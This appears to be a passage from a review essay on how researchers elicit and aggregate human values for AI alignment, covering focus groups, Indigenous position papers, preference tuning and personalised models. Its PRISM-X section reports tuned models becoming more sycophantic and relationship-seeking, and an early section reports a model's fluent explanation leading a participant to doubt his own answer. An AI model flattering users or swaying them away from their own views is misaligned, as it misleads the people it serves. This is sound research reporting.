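Participants can check some of this by reading what a model has concluded about them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat over several weeks with a friendly bot based on Claude Sonnet 4. The bot was not instructed to ask about values. The participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and a language model then answered the same items on their behalf, using only the chats.

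The model matched a participant's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. It tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. When participants compared a chart based on the model's answers with one based on their own questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 chose their own.

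Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread several survey items, and another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that the model's bolder answers suited her better. Fixed items are therefore an imperfect standard for judging the model. Other participants pointed out that they had shown the bot only a small part of their lives.

The most worrying errors concerned topics that never came up. One participant had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2, inferring from his silence that he did not think about it. The model's fluent explanation made him doubt his own rating and begin to agree: "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias and report that several other participants noticed it too. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand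 human values.

This weakens the evidence from Moral Graph Elicitation, where people approved cards that GPT-4 had written for them. People may agree with a well-written description because it is accurate, or only because it is hard to argue with. A blind test would be more informative. Klingefjord and colleagues could show each participant their own card next to one from somebody who gave a similar first answer, and ask which is theirs. If participants could not tell, the interview would have added little to their first answers.

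## Workshops and small-group deliberation

In workshops and focus groups, people can ask each other what they mean, object and change their minds, whereas someone interviewed by a language model has no other participant to disagree with them. Workshop and focus group studies usually involve only a few dozen people, and researchers work from notes, worksheets and transcripts instead of large numbers of votes.

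### Eight focus groups on how a chatbot should talk

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked which rules people from historically marginalised groups in the United States would want a chatbot to follow. The Google DeepMind team ran eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023, two each for women (12 people in total), Latino participants (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asians (12).

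The groups discussed sample conversations between a user and a chatbot. Experts on online abuse first listed harmful themes for each community, such as calling Latino immigrants "illegals". The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on these themes. For each session, they picked 6 to 10 conversations that were neither clearly harmless nor very toxic. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a PhD. The chatbot says the engineer is probably eligible, but after the engineer tells it about their five years in industry, it replies that they are "no longer considered underprivileged".

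Before the session, participants rated how appropriate each conversation was on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion, and participants rated each conversation again after discussing it, without seeing one another's scores. In the scholarship case, one participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't judge and to direct the user to someone who could. A participant also worried about putting people off university, since the cost is already a big obstacle.

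Developers also have rules that caution chatbots against giving unqualified advice. In their discussion, these participants feared that a confident mistake could keep someone from a minority out of higher education. A chatbot that refused to discuss scholarships would follow the developers' rule but still leave this user without help.

Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. A remark that the chatbot "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. They kept rules that only one of them had identified, which protected points that a single reader might miss. They then merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. Outside experts checked the wording against participants' quotations. The participants did not, although they could have said whether a rule captured what they meant.

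### How the rules differed from those of developers

Bergman and colleagues sorted their rules into ten categories, along with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow. They counted some rules more than once. The table shows seven of the categories.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
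| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The developers' emphasis partly reflects convenience. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how machine learning researchers adopted their ethical terms, quotes Anthropic staff who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" because the words are "simple and memorable".

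The gap in impartiality is probably smaller than it looks. One of the STELA rules coded as impartial forbids prejudice against people because of their race, culture or religion. But the definition of "rights-respecting" includes freedom from discrimination, which Claude's rules also mention, so two documents that both oppose discrimination can appear in different rows. The missing concerns are also hard to interpret. Nobody in the focus groups raised the long-term risks of AI, but participants had come to discuss conversations about stereotypes and abuse.

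The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Many PRISM participants asked for a "neutral" model without saying how they would recognise one. A Latino participant in STELA suggested a test for bias, imagining the chatbot describing the United States the way it describes other countries. The participant said it would be "very strange" if the chatbot introduced the country as powerful but known for gun violence. The example shows what the participant meant by bias, and a developer could apply the same test to other cultures.

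Some rules also set priorities between conflicting values. Under one rule, the chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues but "clearly note if one side has a much stronger factual basis". Several participants said that truth should always take priority over politeness. The public constitution in Anthropic's experiment contained no such priorities. STELA still left many conflicts unresolved, including cases where a less harmful answer is also less helpful.

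### What "accessibility" meant in three countries

For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The workshops took place in July and August 2024 and lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. Participants formed 14 groups, each with a trained facilitator, and chose to discuss generative AI in education, public services or the arts.

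Each group tried AI tools, read summaries of local news and mapped the possible consequences of AI on a worksheet. Members voted for the consequences most worth discussing, and one vote was enough to keep a consequence. They then rated the risks and benefits, agreed on an aim and worked backwards from a desirable future to the steps needed to reach it.

Hohendanner and colleagues found that people in all three countries wanted AI to make something valuable accessible, though this took different forms in education. People also differed in what they thought would make AI itself accessible.

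| | Nigeria | Japan and Germany |
|---|---|---|
| What AI should provide in education | Better results from the existing system, despite its limitations | Teaching that adapts to each learner's needs and pace |
| What people need in order to use AI | Affordable tools, internet connections and teachers who understand AI | Mainly digital skills |

German groups also mentioned cost and equipment, so the division is not absolute. But an AI developer who heard only that all three countries want "accessibility" could easily build a personalised tutor that needs a fast connection, which might suit a student in Munich but be useless to one in a Nigerian town with poor internet.

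"Accessibility" is a heading that the researchers gave to wishes from worksheets in several languages, so it was not necessarily the participants' own word, unlike "factual" in PRISM. One Nigerian worksheet did include a wish for learning to become "easily accessible and decentralized", but participants elsewhere may have used different words. Grouping the wishes under one heading may therefore have created some of the apparent agreement between the countries.

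The education groups were asked what would happen if "personal genAI learning companions" became standard, which may have encouraged them to talk about personalisation. Nigerian groups discussed the same question and still emphasised something else, which makes the contrast more convincing. However, the contrast rests on few groups, since all five Nigerian groups chose education but only three Japanese and two German groups did.

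To preserve local concepts, a team in each country coded its own material before the teams merged their codes, and they kept codes that appeared in only one country. One such code was the need to make people aware of generative AI and encourage them to use it, which all five Nigerian groups raised and no group in Japan or Germany did.

### Values that appeared when AI went wrong

People may find it easier to say what they value when something has just gone wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 academic researchers to keep a diary of unsatisfactory exchanges with language models for two weeks. Each participant then joined one of four workshops lasting about three hours. They discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which values were at stake, without a list of values to choose from.

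One participant had asked for publications about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another was planning research with vulnerable people, and the model suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would make the study less true to lived experience. The participant considered this advice unethical. That participant's group later set a goal of using AI to help researchers work with vulnerable people "carefully and responsibly".

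Many of the values were specific to one kind of work, such as scientific integrity, consistent methods and the uniqueness of a research contribution. Others were broader, such as sustainability and care for people. Arzberger and colleagues also separate values that describe the model's behaviour, such as transparency, from values that describe people's own conduct, such as integrity. Participants often wanted the first kind because it supported the second. For example, a researcher might want a model to show its sources so that their own scholarship stays honest.

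Some groups saw not using AI as a way to act on their values. One participant proposed a daily usage limit, and another wanted the model to help people decide whether it was the right tool. People who are only asked which of two responses is better can't say that they would rather have done the work themselves.

The exercise probably shaped some of the values participants named. They rarely named values until asked to in the workshop, and many found it hard to connect an incident to one. A participant annoyed by an overconfident answer may have settled on "intellectual humility" only because the next step required a value. Participants also used the diary to record failures, so values that the models already served well could easily have been left out. All 12 participants came from the researchers' personal academic networks.

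### Indigenous accounts of AI as a relation

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) starts from the question "what should our relationship with AI be?", whereas the STELA rules describe how a chatbot should behave. The paper grew out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. The first had about 35 participants, most of them Indigenous people from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. A smaller group returned for an eight-day writing residency.

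In many Indigenous communities, a protocol is guidelines for starting and maintaining relationships, including those with animals, rocks and wind. The organisers asked whether these relationships should extend to AI and what obligations would follow, and the contributors gave several answers.

- Anishinaabe participants described the *oskabewis*, a respected helper at ceremonies, as a model for AI. People would owe the helper something in return.
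- Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, drew on Lakota relationships with stones to propose a way of building computers. Her steps follow those for building a sweat lodge, a structure used in ceremonies.
- Ashley Cordes, a Coquille scholar, considered how AI could help her tribe manage its affairs and what an AI treated as kin might itself need.
- Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist, drew on decolonial theory to ask whether AI would become a "new colonizer" that takes Indigenous knowledge and wears away languages.

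The working group's paper presents essays, stories, poems and a prototype language app side by side, mostly under their authors' names, without trying to merge them into one position. It rejects the idea of a single "Indigenous perspective", and its contributors state that they do not speak for their communities.

The participants themselves grouped notes from their discussions into seven clusters and then five themes, such as "AI as Skabe (Helper)", in a process much like coding. The paper also prints the earlier lists, so readers can find a warning that elders might end up talking only to machines, which none of the five theme titles conveys.

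The closest thing to a joint statement is a set of seven guidelines, labelled "v.1" because the group expected communities to adapt them. They are not ranked. One guideline places AI systems within the circle of relationships but leaves their status there to each community's protocols, so the contributors could agree that the relationship matters without agreeing on what it should be.

### Why kinship is hard to rate

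Two AI systems could give the same answer to a question about the Hawaiian language even if one company took recordings of elders without permission and the other built its system with the community, which still controls the recordings. Someone who sees only the answers has to rate them equally, although the first company violated an obligation that the second honoured.

PRISM's sliders have a similar limit because they cover only attributes of the model, not what people owe to the AI, to the community whose knowledge it uses or to the land that supplied its minerals. For contributors such as Kite, these obligations are central to whether a system is good, so a high score for helpfulness or safety would not be enough to show that it is.

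A survey question about whether people have obligations to AI systems would miss some of this, because an Anishinaabe participant and a Lakota participant could both say yes with different duties in mind. Other obligations are easier to check. For example, the guidelines say that Indigenous communities must control how others collect and use their data, and an auditor could find out whether a company had asked permission.

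The paper is good evidence that contributors from several traditions have developed relational accounts of AI, but it can't show how widely their communities share these accounts. The organisers invited people for their interest in both Indigenous culture and digital technology, and some of them had already argued for treating AI through kinship in a 2018 essay. The central question was also based on the assumption that a relationship with AI was the right thing to discuss.

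Some omissions were deliberate. Participants kept the audio recordings private and reviewed the text before publication so they could leave out knowledge they did not want to share. The community may therefore have practices that the text does not mention.

### Facilitators and group pressure

A facilitator decides when to ask for an explanation and when to move on, and participants may give way to a confident speaker. The studies took different precautions. In STELA, participants appeared on video but identified themselves only by two letters, and the researcher assisting the moderator stayed off screen. Participants rated each conversation before and after discussing it, so the researchers could have checked whether opinions moved towards those of the group. In their article, Bergman and colleagues analyse the rules but not how the ratings changed.

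Hohendanner and colleagues gave facilitators two hours of training and a written guide, and told them to share out speaking time among participants. Afterwards, participants rated how well the group's results reflected their own views, and the average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5. These ratings are reassuring, but people who had changed their minds under pressure without noticing would also give high ratings.

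The instructions can steer a whole group even when the facilitator is careful. All 14 groups included AI in their desirable future, which Hohendanner and colleagues find notable because the groups were free to leave it out. But participants began each discussion by imagining that AI was already established in schools, public services or the arts. A fairer test would start some groups with a question about improving education that did not mention AI.

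Discussion also makes the members of a group less independent as sources of evidence. Statisticians can adjust for this with a formula:

effective number of people = participants / (1 + (group size − 1) × similarity)

The similarity of answers within a group can be scored from 0, when members agree no more than strangers would, to 1, when they all give the same answer. STELA's 44 participants met in groups averaging 5.5 people. If similarity after discussion were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 14 people interviewed separately. Agreement between groups that never met is therefore more convincing than agreement within one group. In STELA, participants from all four communities wanted accurate information with reliable sources and objected to harmful stereotypes.

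### Finding a concept and measuring its support

Small groups are fairly good at finding concepts that are not too rare. If one person in ten would raise a concept, the chance that at least one of 11 randomly chosen people mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. But if none of the 11 mentions it, up to 24% of the population could still hold the view, at 95% confidence, so its absence is only weak evidence that it is rare. Estimates from real focus groups are less certain, because the members are not a random sample and some people keep quiet.

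Comparisons between groups are even weaker. In STELA, 4 of the 21 rule counts for the women's groups concerned being considerate, compared with none of the 21 for the Latino groups. One or two talkative participants could account for this difference. The communities also discussed different conversations, and the women's included one about motherhood and pay. To compare the communities properly, researchers would have to show them all the same material.

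Developers also cannot put the results straight into a model. Bergman and colleagues did not train one on their rules, and they warn that human raters may interpret the rules differently. A rater who has to decide whether one side of a political dispute has a "much stronger factual basis" needs to know which sources to trust, which is what Ana and Ben disagree about. Keeping the participants' reasons beside each rule as examples could help.

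Some researchers use community knowledge to test models instead. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a method for evaluating healthcare chatbots. Community members contribute data and work with health experts to decide what to measure and how to judge the answers. The people in STELA's focus groups had no such say when the researchers wrote the rules.

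## Training models on what participants said and rated

Workshop participants can explain what they want from an AI, but developers more often train models on simpler evidence, such as which of two responses a person prefers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise good answers much more easily than they describe them. But a choice doesn't show the reason behind it. If Ana picks a response because it cites experts and Ben picks the same one because it mentions their critics, the data contain two identical votes.

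### How choices become one reward

Standard preference tuning gives every response a reward, a number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into a probability:

chance of preferring A to B = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

A standard reward model gives each response one number for everybody and treats disagreement as random noise. Its formula is equivalent to the one Remesh uses to predict votes in Global Dialogues, except that Remesh estimates separate numbers for each participant.

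Developers first train the reward model to predict a large set of recorded choices as closely as possible. It can then score responses that nobody has rated. Developers then train the language model to write responses with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the choices, and a response's reward depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it.

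### How a less popular answer can win

Suppose a user asks whether a disputed food additive is safe. Response A gives the regulators' conclusion, B sets out the evidence on both sides, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of raters, including Ana, rank them A, B, C. The other 40%, including Ben, rank them B, C, A. Raters compare all three pairs equally often.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the best-fitting rewards |
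|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward even though most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three percentages, so the fitting procedure matches only each response's average win rate, which is 70% for B (the average of 40% and 100%), 60% for A and 20% for C.

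Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when preference tuning pools people who disagree, it ranks responses by their average share of wins. This is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo first found the equation behind this result, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. The 2023 proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Real reward models score all responses with one network, which can rank response A below response B even if every rater preferred A.

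B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But if the raters had seen only A and B, without C, A would have won 60% to 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both effects as known weaknesses of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head and can pick a different winner when similar options are added.

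Raters could also gain by lying. If Ana's group pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first, winning 60% of its comparisons to C's 50% and B's 40%.

The later training step can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the original model gives the three responses equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that model has a weight of 0.1. At the theoretical optimum, the tuned model gives B about 95% of the time and A about 5%, even though most raters preferred A.

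### What a count of choices leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer answers without it, training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Yet the information might help a poor student ten times as much as it bothers a rich one, and the choices don't show how strongly each user prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from such comparisons, however many are collected.

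An even split between two responses is just as ambiguous. The raters may all be nearly indifferent, or they may form two camps that each find the other's choice unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can under certain conditions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in rewards for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the two sets combined. The method detected the mixture without data on which quality each rater had judged. It could also flag the additive question as disputed, but a person would still have to find out what the dispute was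 about.

### Rating scales, majorities and the trained model

Developers often simplify ratings before training. If they replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, A wins both of its comparisons in the additive example and comes first, so the same opinions would produce a different model than training on the individual votes would.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. They collected 27,375 ratings, and raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with DPO, changing the rating scale or the treatment of disagreement each time to test how these choices affected the models.

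| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked almost as well, and it also hides disagreement by turning ratings of 1 and 5 into a 3. The benefit may have come from keeping the strength of people's ratings, which majority voting discards. The weak result from requiring full agreement may just reflect a lack of data, because only about 260 of the 1,761 responses qualified.

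Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. This gap was smaller than the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and using only the majority rating.

GPT-4o-mini scored every trained model's toxicity on the same scale, and a lower score counted as better. But a rater who considered a blunt response acceptable might not feel better represented by a model that avoided it. The experiment shows that technical choices change models' behaviour, but not which choice best preserves people's different ideas of toxicity.

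### Personal models for returning PRISM participants

All the methods so far train one model for everybody. In *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own past ratings. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated responses two years earlier. Each compared four models without knowing which was which.

The standard model was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers trained a second copy with DPO on ratings from all PRISM participants. A third copy trained on the same ratings but also learned a short numerical code for each person, which the system placed before that person's messages. The fourth received a written description of the user but no further training.

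Participants held four conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one on a controversial topic and one about their emotional wellbeing. They first chose among single responses from the four models, then chatted with all of them for at least two minutes and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 |
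| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Standard | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The odds of choosing the personalised model over the standard one were 1.46, compared with 1.31 for the pooled model. Pooled tuning produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings that personal tuning did. The personalised model was rated 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, a statistically significant difference. Its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance, and the rankings after the full conversations showed no clear difference between the two.

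Response length explains part of these results. Both tuned models wrote first responses averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 262 for the one with the written description. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a response being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length sharply reduced the pooled model's advantage and removed much of the penalty for written descriptions, but the personalised model kept a significant advantage. Kirk and colleagues caution that written descriptions would probably work better in the most capable models.

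### More flattery and more companionship

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' behaviour from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (such as acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 higher on specificity.

People gave higher ratings to answers with more of any of the three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one more point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, compared with 1.11 for relationship-seeking and 4.88 for specificity. Multiplying each coefficient by the increase in that trait gives a rough contribution of 1.1 rating points for sycophancy, 0.7 for relationship-seeking and 2.2 for specificity, so the extra sycophancy appealed to people less than the more specific answers did.

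Of the 229 PRISM participants who mentioned human-like behaviour in their written answers, a third rejected it. A person may sincerely not want a machine to act human and still enjoy a warm reply, so neither written answers nor ratings automatically overrule the other. But a developer who trains only on ratings will never see the objection. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people like in a short test could harm them over months of use, which their experiment did not measure.

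### Why a small personal gain is weak evidence of shared values

The results of *PRISM-X* suggest that many people liked the same improvements, such as more specific answers, though this does not necessarily mean that people want much the same from AI. The tuned models' advantage over the standard one was similar in all four kinds of conversation, so there is no sign that personal tuning helped more when people discussed their values.

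But pooled tuning can adapt to people indirectly. If users who ask about prayer usually want a religious answer, the pooled model can learn to give one without information about who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may have happened, especially if people returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023. The sample was also better suited to finding shared tastes than rare differences, because 42% of returning participants were born in the United Kingdom or the United States and only 14 people were born in Asia outside the Middle East.

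People's answers were not perfectly consistent either. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of trials. Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% by chance, although its overall ranking of the models was close to the human one. This matters for CIP's proposed tests of digital twins, since a simulation can match a population's averages while misjudging most of the people in it.

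Participants found methods that use people's ratings or stated preferences more acceptable, on average, than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics (74 versus 53 out of 100).

### What people asked for and what they rewarded

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, from October 2026, compares stated wishes with ratings more directly. The researchers used PRISM's original data, covering 1,396 people and 29,347 responses, to try to predict which of two responses to the same message a person would rate higher. A simple model trained on other people's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. The researchers then added different kinds of information about the person, or replaced the simple model with a more flexible one.

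| Change to the simple model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More flexible model, no personal information | +1.11 |
| The person's written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Which AI models the person had liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's written description of an ideal AI | +0.06 |
| The person's slider scores | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

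Out of 1,000 pairs, the simple model would get 658 right. The written feedback would raise this to 659, and the more flexible model to 669. Personal information can make predictions worse because the model may pick up chance patterns in the training data.

Ratings depended heavily on features the sliders did not cover. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings raised scores by 1.93 points, while refusals and disclaimers lowered them by 2.14.

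People's concrete written requests helped explain these ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length almost no weight. People's relative priorities on the sliders, such as caring more about factuality than creativity, didn't predict how much they valued length.

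This is unsurprising, because no slider asked about length. A fairer test is whether people who prioritised an attribute favoured responses with more of it. When the researchers measured the attributes from the text, they found almost no such link. But some of these measures were crude. The one for factual and informative content counted numbers and capitalised words, so an invented date would count as much as a real one. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each AI model, the link was clear: people who cared relatively more about factuality gave higher ratings to models that others found factual. The sliders therefore measured real preferences, though at a more general level than the wording of a response.

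The small gain from written descriptions of an ideal AI needs similar caution. The researchers measured how closely each response resembled the description in meaning. A person who wrote "never flatter me" wants responses without flattery, but those responses need not resemble that sentence in meaning. Software that followed the description as an instruction might predict the person's ratings better.

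Individuals differ more than the gain of 0.13 points might suggest. The average effect of length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But those people are hard to identify from a median of six conversations each. When the researchers estimated each person's preferences separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates were almost uncorrelated, which simulations showed is to be expected with so little data.

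### Choosing among similar responses

Even a thousand ratings from one person can't reveal a preference if the responses never differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but is offered only an apple or a banana. Similarly, users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" might want different replies, some drawing on their faith and others secular. If every candidate reply is secular, religious users can only choose the one with the best wording, and the reward model can't learn that they wanted a reply that draws on their faith.

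Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. Two contrasts came from research based on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus individual self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then collected ordinary responses to the same prompts from 21 models. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and the range they covered included only 41% of people's preferences.

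When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from the same model, an average of only 15% of the sets contained at least one response that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

They also tested whether the lack of variety affects training. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o choose whichever response better fitted a particular value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on those choices. With PRISM's original responses, the tuned models expressed that value more strongly than the untuned ones in only about half of comparisons, no better than chance. With the more varied responses, they did so in roughly 70% to 90%. The personal gain in *PRISM-X* may therefore also have been small because the ratings behind the personalised model contained little information about such values.

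A set of candidate responses works like a closed survey question with options written by a model. Instructing the model to represent diverse values improves the list, but which values appear still depends on the model. The list might include religious and secular advice about grief but omit a duty to ancestors that matters to the person reading it. Zhang and colleagues measured variety on two contrasts that survey researchers had already identified, so their results can't show how often less familiar concepts are missing.

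### Adding written explanations to choices

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a much larger dataset than PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Written feedback | After each conversation | On 44% of comparisons |

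The explanations can show some of the reasons behind a choice. One participant preferred a response about parenting because it recognised that "each child develops at their own pace". Someone else could choose the same response because it was polite, and their explanations would show the difference. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also compare people's reasons for choosing between the same responses.

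Explanations are an imperfect record of why people choose one response over another. PRISM participants used sliders to rate their reasons. Their ratings closely matched the qualities they saw in the response, such as helpfulness, but had little connection with measured features such as length. A person may sincerely call an answer informative without noticing that its length made it seem so. That impression may still be more useful than the length to a developer who wants to know what people value.

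Standard DPO would train only on the choices, not the explanations. Zhang and colleagues point to newer methods that include written reasons in training. A developer could also group people by the reasons they give and train a separate reward for each group, so that Ana's and Ben's votes no longer count as the same. Someone would first have to decide which reasons belong together, and a single category for "accurate" would put Ana and Ben back in the same group.

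## Whether combining answers requires a common scale

A developer can train one reward on Ana's reasons and another on Ben's, but when a user asks whether a food additive is safe, the model still has to reply. The strongest argument that this moment brings back a common scale comes from Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*. It runs as follows:

1. Basic values such as liberty, honesty and mercy have no common measure.
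2. Developers can respect this by scoring each value separately and discarding an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on one. The options that remain are called the Pareto frontier.
3. A system that acts has to pick one option from the frontier.
4. It can do so through an implicit weighting of the values, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision in each case.
5. Weighting the values is commensuration. Arbitrary picking gives up the claim to be aligned, and asking a person every time is impractical.

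Spizzirri concludes that methods with several objectives "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it".

### Whether choosing implies weights

Suppose a user asks an AI what it thinks of her first novel, and someone has scored three possible replies from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 8 | 3 |
| Mild criticism | 6 | 5.5 |
| Mostly praise | 5 | 7 |

Blunt criticism, mild criticism and praise are all on the Pareto frontier, but a system that adds up weighted scores never selects mild criticism. It selects blunt criticism when honesty has more than 57% of the weight, and praise when honesty has less.

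But a developer could set a minimum of 6 for honesty and have the model choose the kindest reply that meets it. This rule selects mild criticism without comparing a point of honesty with a point of kindness, so a choice doesn't require weights. Spizzirri could rightly answer that the minimum hides a trade-off, since it gives up some kindness for honesty. Someone also has to defend the number 6. But a trade-off in one case doesn't show that a common unit exists. If someone chooses consistently, we can assign numbers to their choices afterwards, and those numbers may record only the order of preference.

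Two of Spizzirri's three ways of choosing don't use a common scale either. His objections to them, about practicality and legitimacy, are weaker in some cases than in others. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not when the stakes are grave. Asking a person is impractical for millions of chats, but not for a few decisions about organ transplant policy.

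A vote share measures only how much support an answer has, so pooling raters by majority vote does not put incommensurable values on a common scale, although Spizzirri says it does. Averaging reward scores does require a common scale, because it assumes a unit of value.

In practice, most alignment researchers assume a common scale. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 90% treated them as measurable and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The high figures are partly a result of how they found the papers, which was by searching for work that cited four well-known studies, mostly about training models on human preferences. The reviewers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable,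 but only about half the time on whether it treated them as fixed or changing. The survey is good evidence that assuming a common scale is habitual in one branch of the field, but it doesn't show that combining answers requires one.

### Values without a unit and options without a ranking

The claim that values lack a common measure comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that genuine goods can conflict in ways that no formula settles. On Spizzirri's reading, there are no correct weights for researchers to discover. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. For example, someone who loves a friend and uses a hammer isn't rating the friend higher on the same scale. Some moral theories go further. London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, for Kantians, putting a price on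 a person is wrong even if it can be done.

People can sometimes compare options that lack a common unit. Ruth Chang, whose work on hard choices Wang builds on, distinguishes such options from those that can't be compared at all. Wang gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better on one value, so both are on the Pareto frontier, but people can tell that preventing the Holocaust matters more without a unit that measures both.

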